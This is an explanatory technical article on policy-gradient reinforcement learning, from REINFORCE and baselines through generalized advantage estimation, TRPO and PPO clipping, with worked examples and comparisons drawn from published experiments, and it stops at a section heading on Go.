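# Policy gradients in game play and language-model alignment, from AlphaGo to RLHF

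## What is a policy gradient, and why must it be estimated?

Policy gradient methods are a family of techniques in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The model being trained is called a *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. These probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A large language model has billions of them. The *policy gradient* is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the average reward fastest.

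Google DeepMind used a policy-gradient method to train part of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and OpenAI used another for OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, policy-gradient algorithms then made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) popular for language models. In RLHF, a model learns to write responses that score well on a measure fitted to human judgements. Computing an exact policy gradient would require going through every game the policy could play, or every response it could write. Nobody can do that, so every system estimates the gradient from samples, and the methods differ mainly in how they turn samples into an estimate.

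### States, actions, trajectories and rewards

In Go, the *state* is the position on the board, and an *action* is the placing of a stone. A *trajectory* is a complete game, from the empty board to the last move. The *reward* comes only at the end, for example 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A policy with parameters $\theta$ gives action $a$ in state $s$ the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$.

Writing text can be described in the same terms. Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia. The state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the trajectory is the whole response up to the token that ends it. Han and Hu (2026) use this setup in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, where every token gets a reward of zero except the last, which gets the score of the finished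 response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The next state is just the old text with the new token added, whereas in Go it also depends on the opponent's reply.

### Why the reward has no slope to follow

Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error at the output. This works for an image classifier because its error is a smooth function of the probabilities it outputs. When a network plays a game or writes a response, the chain rule cannot be applied at two points.

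The first break is the sampling. A Go program draws a single move from its probabilities, so a very small change to a parameter either leaves the drawn move the same or switches it to a different one. The second break is the judge. This may be the rules for counting territory in Go, a human reader who prefers one answer to another, or a checker that compares a final number with the correct one, and none of these has a derivative with respect to the stones or the words. In RLHF the judge is usually a neural network, which does have derivatives, but its input is still a string of discrete, sampled tokens.

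The *expected* reward, however, is smooth. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ for its reward and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability. Then the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

Changing the parameters changes only how likely each trajectory is, not its reward. These probabilities change smoothly, so $J$ has a gradient. Computing the gradient exactly is impractical because it requires a sum over all possible trajectories, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

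### From a sum to an average: REINFORCE

A short piece of algebra turns this hopeless sum into something that sampling can approximate. Differentiate $J$, remembering that $R(\tau)$ does not depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

As it stands this is not an average of anything, because the weights $\nabla p_\theta(\tau)$ are not probabilities. But the chain rule gives the derivative of a logarithm as

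$$\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\nabla p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla p_\theta(\tau) = p_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau).$$

Substituting this puts the probability back in front:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over trajectories that the policy itself produces. One step remains, since $p_\theta(\tau)$ includes things that nobody may know, such as how an opponent replies. Written out, with $d_0$ for the chance of each starting state and $P$ for the chance of each next state,

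$$p_\theta(\tau) = d_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and every term without $\theta$ in it has a gradient of zero. Only the policy's own terms survive:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

So a trainer needs no formula for the opponent or for the judge. It is enough to play the game or write the response, see what reward comes back, and know the policy's own probabilities. (The argument does assume that the opponent's behaviour does not depend on $\theta$.)

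Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the resulting method its name, REINFORCE, which stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The phrase is a description of the update:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, (R - b) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $b$ is a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the reward, which can be zero for now. The remaining factor, which Williams called the eligibility and later authors call the score, is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled actions more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the reward is above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is below. For a language model, we sample a response, add up the log-probabilities of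 its tokens, multiply the total by the reward minus the baseline, and backpropagate. Backpropagation works because the log-probability of a *given* token is a smooth function of the parameters, even though sampling the token is not a smooth operation.

Williams proved that the average update equals $\alpha$ times the true gradient, but a single update can point almost anywhere. He also reported that REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it worked, and slower still when a reward arrived only at the end of an episode. This is because, if a Go player wins after making 120 moves, the formula gives all 120 the same multiplier, including the blunders. The policy learns to avoid blunders only over many games, because they turn up more often in losses than in wins.

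### The policy gradient theorem

Seven years later Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, put the gradient in a form that separates one decision from another. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the reward that the policy can expect from here on if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual, and let $d^\pi(s)$ measure how often the policy visits state $s$. The *policy gradient theorem* is

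$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The policy gradient adds up, over all states and actions, how much a change in the parameters would shift each action's probability, multiplied by how well that action turns out. Each state counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

Surprisingly, the formula has no term for the change in $d^\pi$, which would be very hard to estimate. One would expect such a term because changing the policy changes which states it reaches, as when a Go player who changes openings reaches different middle games. The proof starts from the value of a state, which is the average of $Q^\pi$ over the policy's actions, and applies the product rule. This gives one part in which the action probabilities change and another in which $Q^\pi$ changes. But $Q^\pi$ can change only through the values of later states, so the second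 part is the original problem again, one step later. Repeating this expansion leaves only terms of the first kind, one for every state that the policy reaches.

REINFORCE is the special case that replaces $Q^\pi$ with the observed reward. Other substitutes are possible, such as the prediction of a second network, called a critic. Lan's *From REINFORCE to Dr. GRPO* uses the theorem to show how the many algorithms now used to train language models are related.

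### Bias, variance and the baseline

An *estimator* is a formula that turns sampled trajectories into an approximation of the gradient. Its *bias* is the difference between its long-run average and the true gradient, and collecting more samples doesn't reduce it. Its *variance* is the mean squared distance of single estimates from their own average, and averaging $n$ independent estimates divides it by $n$. One can often reduce variance by accepting some bias. For example, giving distant rewards less weight than near ones makes the estimates vary less, but moves their average slightly away from the true gradient.

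A baseline reduces variance without that cost, provided that it does not depend on the action taken. The proof takes one line. In any state, the baseline contributes on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all the actions sum to one whatever the parameters are, so subtracting the same baseline from every action's reward does not change the expected gradient. The baseline can vary with the state or prompt. It can even use the rewards of other responses to the same prompt because, as Han and Hu point out, those are independent of the response being evaluated.

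A small example shows how much the choice matters. A policy can give two answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. A single parameter, the logit $\theta$, sets the probability of the good answer through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and currently $p = 0.25$. The expected reward is $p$, and its true gradient is $p(1-p) = 0.1875$. The score is $1 - p = 0.75$ for the good answer and $-p = -0.25$ for the bad one. Each one-sample estimate is the reward minus the baseline, multiplied by the score.

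| Baseline | Estimate after a good answer (probability 0.25) | Estimate after a bad answer (probability 0.75) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1055 |
| 0.25, the mean reward | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.0469 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

All three estimators give the correct gradient on average. Without a baseline, three samples in four contribute nothing, because their score is multiplied by a reward of zero. With the mean reward as baseline, a bad answer counts as worse than expected and pushes the policy a little towards the good one. This reduces the variance by a factor of 2.25, so 100 samples give as precise an estimate as 225 did without a baseline. With a baseline of 0.75, every sample gives the exact gradient.

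### Which baseline is best?

The mean reward is the customary baseline, but it is not the best one in this example. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013) cites a formula that Peter Dayan found in 1990 for problems with two actions. The best baseline weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action, which here gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2001) showed that the variance under any baseline $b$ is the lowest attainable variance plus a weighted squared distance from the best baseline. In this example, the added term is $0.1875\,(b - 0.75)^2$.

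Using the mean reward as the baseline can even increase the variance. If, after training, the policy gives the good answer nine times in ten, the mean reward has risen to 0.9 while the best baseline has fallen to 0.1. The variance is then 0.0009 with no baseline and 0.0576 with the mean, 64 times as much.

With many parameters no single number can usually remove all the noise, but there is still a best constant, an average of the reward in which each trajectory counts in proportion to the squared length of its score:

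$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\, \lVert \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) \rVert^2\big]}.$$

This equals the mean reward only if reward and squared score length are uncorrelated. Han and Hu argue that they are correlated in language models, because longer responses have longer scores and tend to get higher rewards, so the mean "may be far from optimal". But Weaver and Tao proved that in tasks that run indefinitely, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount on later rewards approaches zero.

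The practical benefit of the better formula is less clear. Computing the score length of every response takes a lot of computation, so Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, assumed that the square of that length grows in proportion to the number of tokens. This let them use a mean reward in which each response is weighted by its number of tokens. They compared this with GRPO, which subtracts the plain mean for each prompt and also divides by the spread of the rewards. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, single attempts succeeded 68.5% of the time with the weighted mean and 68.0% with GRPO. On the 2025 problems, the rates were 50.0% and 50.2%. These differences are too small to show which method is better. Williams had similarly described the results of Dayan's early simulations as a slight improvement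 over the mean.

A baseline can affect where training ends up as well as the variance of the estimate. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies a one-step problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. It uses the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. The minimum-variance baseline can drop below 0.7 in this problem. Every draw of the second-best action then earns more than the baseline, so the policy draws that action more often, and training can settle on it permanently. The paper proves that this happens with positive probability, and that a different baseline with higher variance leads to the best action with probability 1. Its experiments with the ordinary policy gradient showed similar tendencies. These results give some support to using the customary mean as a baseline,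 since it often lies above the minimum-variance value late in training and so makes the policy slower to commit to one action.

### Learning from another policy's samples

Everything so far assumes that the samples come from the policy in training. Often they come from a slightly older copy, because sampling is slow and trainers want to reuse what they have. The correction is the *importance ratio*, the probability of an action under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. If $q$ is the sampling policy and $f$ is any quantity of interest, then

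$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[f(a)] = \sum_a \pi(a) f(a) = \sum_a q(a)\, \frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}\, f(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\Big[\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}\, f(a)\Big],$$

as long as $q$ gives some probability to everything that $\pi$ might do. Say that an older policy gave the good and bad answers equally often. The ratios are then 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for the good answer and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for the bad one. Half of the old samples have reward 1, each counts for 0.5, and the weighted average is 0.25, which is the expected reward of the new policy.

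For a whole trajectory, the ratio is the product of the ratios of its actions, so small differences compound. A response of 1,000 tokens, each just 1% more likely under the new policy, gets a weight of about 21,000. A handful of such responses can dominate a batch's estimate. The estimate is still unbiased, but *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (Cesani, Papini and Restelli, 2026) notes that the variance of these weights can easily diverge, even for simple policies over continuous actions.

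It helps, then, to have a measure of how far apart two policies are. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio under the first policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order in which the policies are compared. For the two policies just described, it is 0.131 in one direction and 0.144 in the other. Trainers use it to keep single updates small and, in RLHF, to penalize a language model for moving away from the model it started as.

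### The alternative: learning values

The main alternative to policy gradients is value-based learning, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to and takes the action with the highest estimate. Sutton and colleagues listed its drawbacks when it was the dominant approach. It aims at deterministic policies, but the best policy is sometimes random, as in rock-paper-scissors against an observant opponent. An arbitrarily small change in one estimate can also switch the chosen action, and several standard value-based algorithms fail to settle on any policy even in simple problems. Under a policy gradient, a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in behaviour. But value-based methods learned much faster than REINFORCE, and Sutton and colleagues concluded that a policy gradient method also seemed to need a learned value function to reduce its variance and learn quickly.

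## How do critics and PPO make the updates steadier?

REINFORCE multiplies the score of every action in a game by the same number, the final reward minus a baseline. Actor-critic methods replace that number with a separate estimate for each action. They train two networks together, the *actor*, which is the policy, and the *critic*, which predicts the reward still to come. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017, adds a rule that removes the incentive for large changes to the policy in one update. The critic makes each gradient estimate less noisy, and the rule limits the damage from a bad estimate.

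### What the critic learns

The critic takes a state $s$ and outputs $V(s)$, a prediction of the reward that the policy will collect from there on. In Go, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, this is the policy's chance of winning from the current position. The *advantage* of an action is the difference that the action makes:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $V^\pi$ is the true value that the critic approximates. A move with an advantage of 0.2 gives a chance of winning 20 percentage points above the policy's average in that position. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that multiplying each action's score by its true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. But nobody knows the true advantage, so trainers estimate it with the critic's help.

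Training the critic is ordinary regression. The policy plays a batch of games, the trainer records the reward $R_t$ that followed each state, and backpropagation adjusts the critic's parameters $\phi$ to reduce

$$\sum_t \big(V_\phi(s_t) - R_t\big)^2.$$

The outcome of one game is a noisy label, but over many similar positions the critic's predictions move towards the average outcome. The values change whenever the policy does, so the critic has to keep learning.

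Schulman and colleagues update the policy before the critic, using the old critic to compute the advantages. If they trained the critic on the batch of games first, it could fit those games so closely that it predicted every outcome exactly. All the advantages would then be zero, and so would the gradient.

A wrong critic adds no bias if it serves only as a baseline, because $V(s_t)$ does not depend on the action taken in $s_t$. *Bootstrapping*, which means using the critic's prediction for a later state in place of reward that has not yet arrived, can add bias because the later state does depend on that action. Suppose a Go critic overrates positions in which the player has captured many stones. Moves that capture stones then get too much credit, and the gradient pushes the policy towards them however many games the batch contains.

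### Generalized advantage estimation

The simplest bootstrapped estimate compares two consecutive predictions. The *one-step error*, also known as the temporal-difference error, is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The error $\delta_t$ is the reward at step $t$ plus the prediction after the action, minus the prediction before it. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With an exact critic, $\delta_t$ would equal the discounted advantage on average.

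One can also wait $k$ steps before bootstrapping. This amounts to adding up $k$ discounted one-step errors. The predictions in between cancel, which leaves

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \Big(\gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big) - V(s_t).$$

A larger $k$ brings in more observed reward and less prediction, which generally means less bias and more variance. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) averages the estimates for all $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step. The average collapses into a short formula:

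$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

An example episode has three actions, a reward of 1 at the end and no discount ($\gamma = 1$). The critic's values for the three states are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The one-step errors are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. GAE is easiest to compute backwards from the last action. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the third advantage is 0.6, the second is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.37, and the first is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.37 = 0.4515.

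| Action | Critic's value before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4515 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point, so all three actions get credit because the episode ended well. If the second action was a mistake, the policy can learn this only from other episodes. With $\lambda = 0$, the second action gets −0.2 because the critic's prediction fell after it, regardless of how the episode ended.

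If the third state's true value was 0.8 rather than the critic's estimate of 0.4, the second action's one-step error should have been +0.2. With $\lambda = 0$, training makes this good action less likely in every batch until the critic improves. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic's mistake lowers the second action's advantage only from 0.39 to 0.37, and with $\lambda = 1$ it has no effect on the advantage.

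Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ trade bias against variance, but $\gamma < 1$ biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, while $\lambda < 1$ biases it only if the critic is wrong. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best for balancing a pole on a cart, and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best for teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. They found the bias at $\lambda = 0$ prohibitively large. When the robot had to stand up from lying on its back, $\lambda = 0.96$ and $\lambda = 1$ did about equally well.

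A fixed $\lambda$ becomes a problem in long episodes. With $\lambda = 0.95$, an error 100 steps later has a weight of only 0.006, so in a response of 1,000 tokens the final reward affects the early tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) therefore set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the length of the episode. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1,000 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.998, and the estimate based on the full outcome keeps a weight of about 0.14 even at the first token.

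### Why one large step can ruin a policy

Trainers like to take several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step they need the importance ratio, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$. The resulting *surrogate objective* is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t\, \hat A_t\big],$$

with the average taken over the old policy's samples. At the old parameters its gradient is the policy gradient. Further away it can mislead, partly because the ratio corrects the choice of action but not the choice of states: the batch still contains the states that the old policy visited. As Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put it, a sufficiently small step that improves the surrogate also improves the true reward, but this gives no guidance on how big a step to take.

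Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.1, and the action occurs once in the batch and by luck gets an estimated advantage of 0.4. Its term in the surrogate grows in proportion to the ratio, which reaches its maximum of 10 when the new policy always takes this action. If the policy goes that far, the next batch will contain no other action in that state, and so no evidence that the others were better. Because a policy produces its own training data, a bad step also worsens the data for later steps, whereas an image classifier still has the same training images after a bad step.

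Steps of equal length in parameter space can change a policy's probabilities by very different amounts. For a policy with two actions and a single logit, raising the logit from 0 to 2 changes the first action's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 6 to 8 changes the probability from 0.9975 to 0.9997. It therefore makes more sense to limit the change in the probabilities, which the KL divergence measures, than to limit only the length of the step.

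### Trust regions

*Trust region policy optimization* (TRPO) starts from a guarantee. Write $J$ for the true expected reward and $\hat J$ for the value that the surrogate predicts, which is the old policy's reward plus the expected gain computed on the old policy's states. Schulman and colleagues proved that

$$J(\text{new}) \ge \hat J(\text{new}) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

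where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. The two sides are equal when the policy does not change. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side above its starting value must therefore earn more true reward, so a trainer who always maximises the right-hand side can never make the policy worse.

Taken literally, the bound is far too cautious. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, and the permitted steps are tiny. TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, and replaces the maximum over all states with the average over the states in the batch:

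$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t \hat A_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \Vert \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta.$$

These changes allow steps large enough to be useful, but they give up the strict guarantee, which also assumed exact advantages. With the limit $\delta$ set to 0.01, TRPO trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that later studies also used. The natural policy gradient, which uses a fixed penalty coefficient instead of the limit, did well on the swimmer and the cart-pole but never learned to hop or walk forwards.

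### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO needs second-order calculations, and it does not work with networks that share parameters between policy and critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a similar effect using ordinary gradient steps. Their main objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

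Here $\epsilon$ is a hyperparameter, usually 0.2, unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in TRPO's bound. At 0.2, the clip function leaves ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 unchanged and replaces any ratio outside that range with the nearer limit. Inside the range, the two terms are equal, so clipping doesn't affect the gradient. Outside it, the result depends on the sign of the advantage.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient from this sample |
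|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 (clipped) | None |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 (unclipped) | Makes the action less likely |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 (unclipped) | Makes the action more likely |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 (clipped) | None |

In the first row, a good action is already 50% more likely than when the batch began. The clipped term is a constant, so making the action still more likely does not increase the objective. In the last row, a bad action has already lost half its probability, and reducing it further does not increase the objective either. In the two middle rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates from other samples, and the gradient still corrects it. Without the minimum, clipping would remove the gradient in these cases too, and these samples would no longer help correct the mistake.

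Each PPO iteration runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, computes the advantages with GAE, makes several passes through the batch with the clipped objective, and then discards the batch. The full objective also includes the critic's squared error and sometimes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. Samples that are many updates old need other corrections, such as the V-trace method used in AlphaStar.

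Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. The best KL penalty with an adaptive coefficient averaged 0.74, and the best with a fixed coefficient averaged 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because one task ended far below the random policy. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30. Over the last 100 episodes, it led in 19, while ACER, a more complicated actor-critic method that reuses old data, led in 28.

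### Clipping is not a hard limit

Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further outside the clipping range, but the objective doesn't prevent the move. Every ratio is exactly 1 at the start of an update, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that a steep surrogate can move the policy arbitrarily far in that step.

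Clipping does not pull a ratio back once it has passed the limit in the direction that its advantage favours. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, proved that the clipped objective has the same gradient as a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample, and their training curves for the two versions were indistinguishable on five MuJoCo tasks. The coefficient is zero unless the sample is clipped, in which case it is just large enough to cancel the sample's gradient, not reverse it. Because all samples share the same parameters, updates from other samples can still move the ratio further past the limit.

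Clipping also acts only on actions that occur in the batch, as *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the batch contains only the first, an update could change the probabilities to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The sampled action's ratio would still be 1, so clipping would do nothing, but the KL divergence would be 0.64, 64 times the limit TRPO used.

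Many implementations therefore also measure the KL divergence during the update and stop early if it grows too large. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) gives a second reason for keeping it small. Clipping can bias the gradient because it drops some samples and keeps others. When the divergence is small, most ratios stay near 1, where clipping has no effect.

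### How much of PPO's lead came from clipping?

OpenAI's standard PPO code differed from TRPO in more than the objective. Engstrom and colleagues listed nine additional details, among them scaling the rewards, normalising the observations, initialising the networks in a particular way and lowering the learning rate during training. They trained PPO and TRPO with and without such details on three MuJoCo tasks, averaging each result over at least 80 agents. They also trained a version of PPO that kept such details but did not clip.

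| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with the details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the details and TRPO without them, and PPO leads by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three tasks. When neither method has the details, PPO trails by 56 points on the first task and leads by 99 and 88 on the other two. When both have them, PPO leads by 242 and 47 points on the first two tasks but trails by 224 on the third, Humanoid. Most of PPO's apparent lead therefore came from the details.

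The evidence against clipping itself is weaker. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the study by Engstrom and colleagues as finding that PPO without clipping performs indistinguishably from the full algorithm. This matches the Humanoid results, but on Walker2d the unclipped version scored 425 points less, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The tuning also favoured the unclipped version, because the study searched for its best combination of details but used the standard combination for ordinary PPO.

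Tuning probably also explains why removing clipping was so much worse in the original PPO paper. Schulman and colleagues kept the other settings fixed when they removed clipping, but Engstrom and colleagues found that the unclipped policy worked best with learning rates five to eight times smaller than those for standard PPO. It seems that small steps can largely replace clipping, and that clipping lets a trainer use larger ones.

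The same study measured how far the policies moved. On Humanoid, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the clipping range, but the average KL divergence stayed small with or without the implementation details. Without them it rose throughout training, whereas with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Both versions clipped in the same way, so the details affected the size of the updates as well as the final score.

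Later work mostly supports the emphasis on details. According to the economics survey, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 250,000 agents and traced most of the variation in results to observation normalisation, initialisation and the learning-rate schedule. Colletti and Holzinger add that the group still recommended clipping among the five policy objectives it compared, though it did not test a KL penalty on its own. They also cite Hsu and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty matched or beat clipping outside the usual MuJoCo set-up.

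### How close are the estimates to the true gradient?

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) stopped PPO and TRPO at several points in training on MuJoCo tasks to test their gradient estimates. They compared estimates from about 2,000 state-action pairs, the usual batch size for these tasks, with a near-exact gradient computed from ten million pairs. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

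The gradient estimated from a typical batch matched the true gradient poorly, and their similarity was sometimes zero or negative. The match was worse on Humanoid than on the easier tasks, and worse later in training. A batch of 2,000 pairs also contains less information than 2,000 independent pairs would, because the pairs come from far fewer episodes.

Yet the agents kept improving, perhaps partly because even a low similarity is informative in a space with many dimensions. In a network with 30,000 parameters, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.006 in absolute value, so a similarity of 0.1 is well above chance. A small step along an estimate with that similarity gives, on average, a tenth of the improvement of an equally long step along the exact gradient, and the errors of successive batches partly cancel.

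The critic fitted its training targets well, but its predictions were off by about 50% from the true values on Walker2d. At the usual batch size, it reduced the variance only slightly compared with no baseline, and much less than a near-exact value function did. Even so, agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that steps that raised the surrogate raised the true reward early in training but often lowered it later. Much larger batches mostly fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO, so noise cannot be the only cause.

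A follow-up, *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023), repeated the measurement at 20 points during training. The gradient estimates were much worse for the policy's part of the objective than for the critic's. The paper found no clear link between gradient quality and how well the agent learned, and suggested that each affects the other, since a better policy also changes how hard its gradient is to estimate.

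Wei and colleagues give a formula that separates noise from bias. For a batch of $B$ episodes, the expected similarity to the true gradient is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the similarity between the estimator's long-run average and the true gradient, and $\nu$ is the *noise scale*, the variance of a one-episode estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient. A larger batch reduces the effect of $\nu$ but can never raise the similarity above $c$. Suppose that bootstrapping from a critic gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and an unbiased method without a critic gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 10 episodes, the similarities are 0.24 with the critic and 0.10 without. At 1,500 episodes both are 0.77, and with 100,000 the method without a critic is close to 1 while the other stays at 0.80.

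Their experiments on two control tasks, with five runs per setting, broadly follow this pattern. They compared PPO with a method that has no critic and instead subtracts the average reward of episodes from the same starting state. On Pendulum, where the policy has to swing up a pole, the method without a critic overtook the most heavily bootstrapped PPO at 4 episodes per batch when episodes lasted 5 steps, at 256 when they lasted 25 steps, and at 65,536 when they lasted 200. On HalfCheetah, a harder running task, PPO with little bootstrapping was still ahead at 65,536 episodes of 200 steps. The measured noise scales were higher for longer episodes and for HalfCheetah, consistent with the earlier finding that harder tasks give worse estimates. A critic is therefore most useful when episodes are long and batches are small, even if its predictions are far from accurate.

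## Did policy gradients produce superhuman Go?

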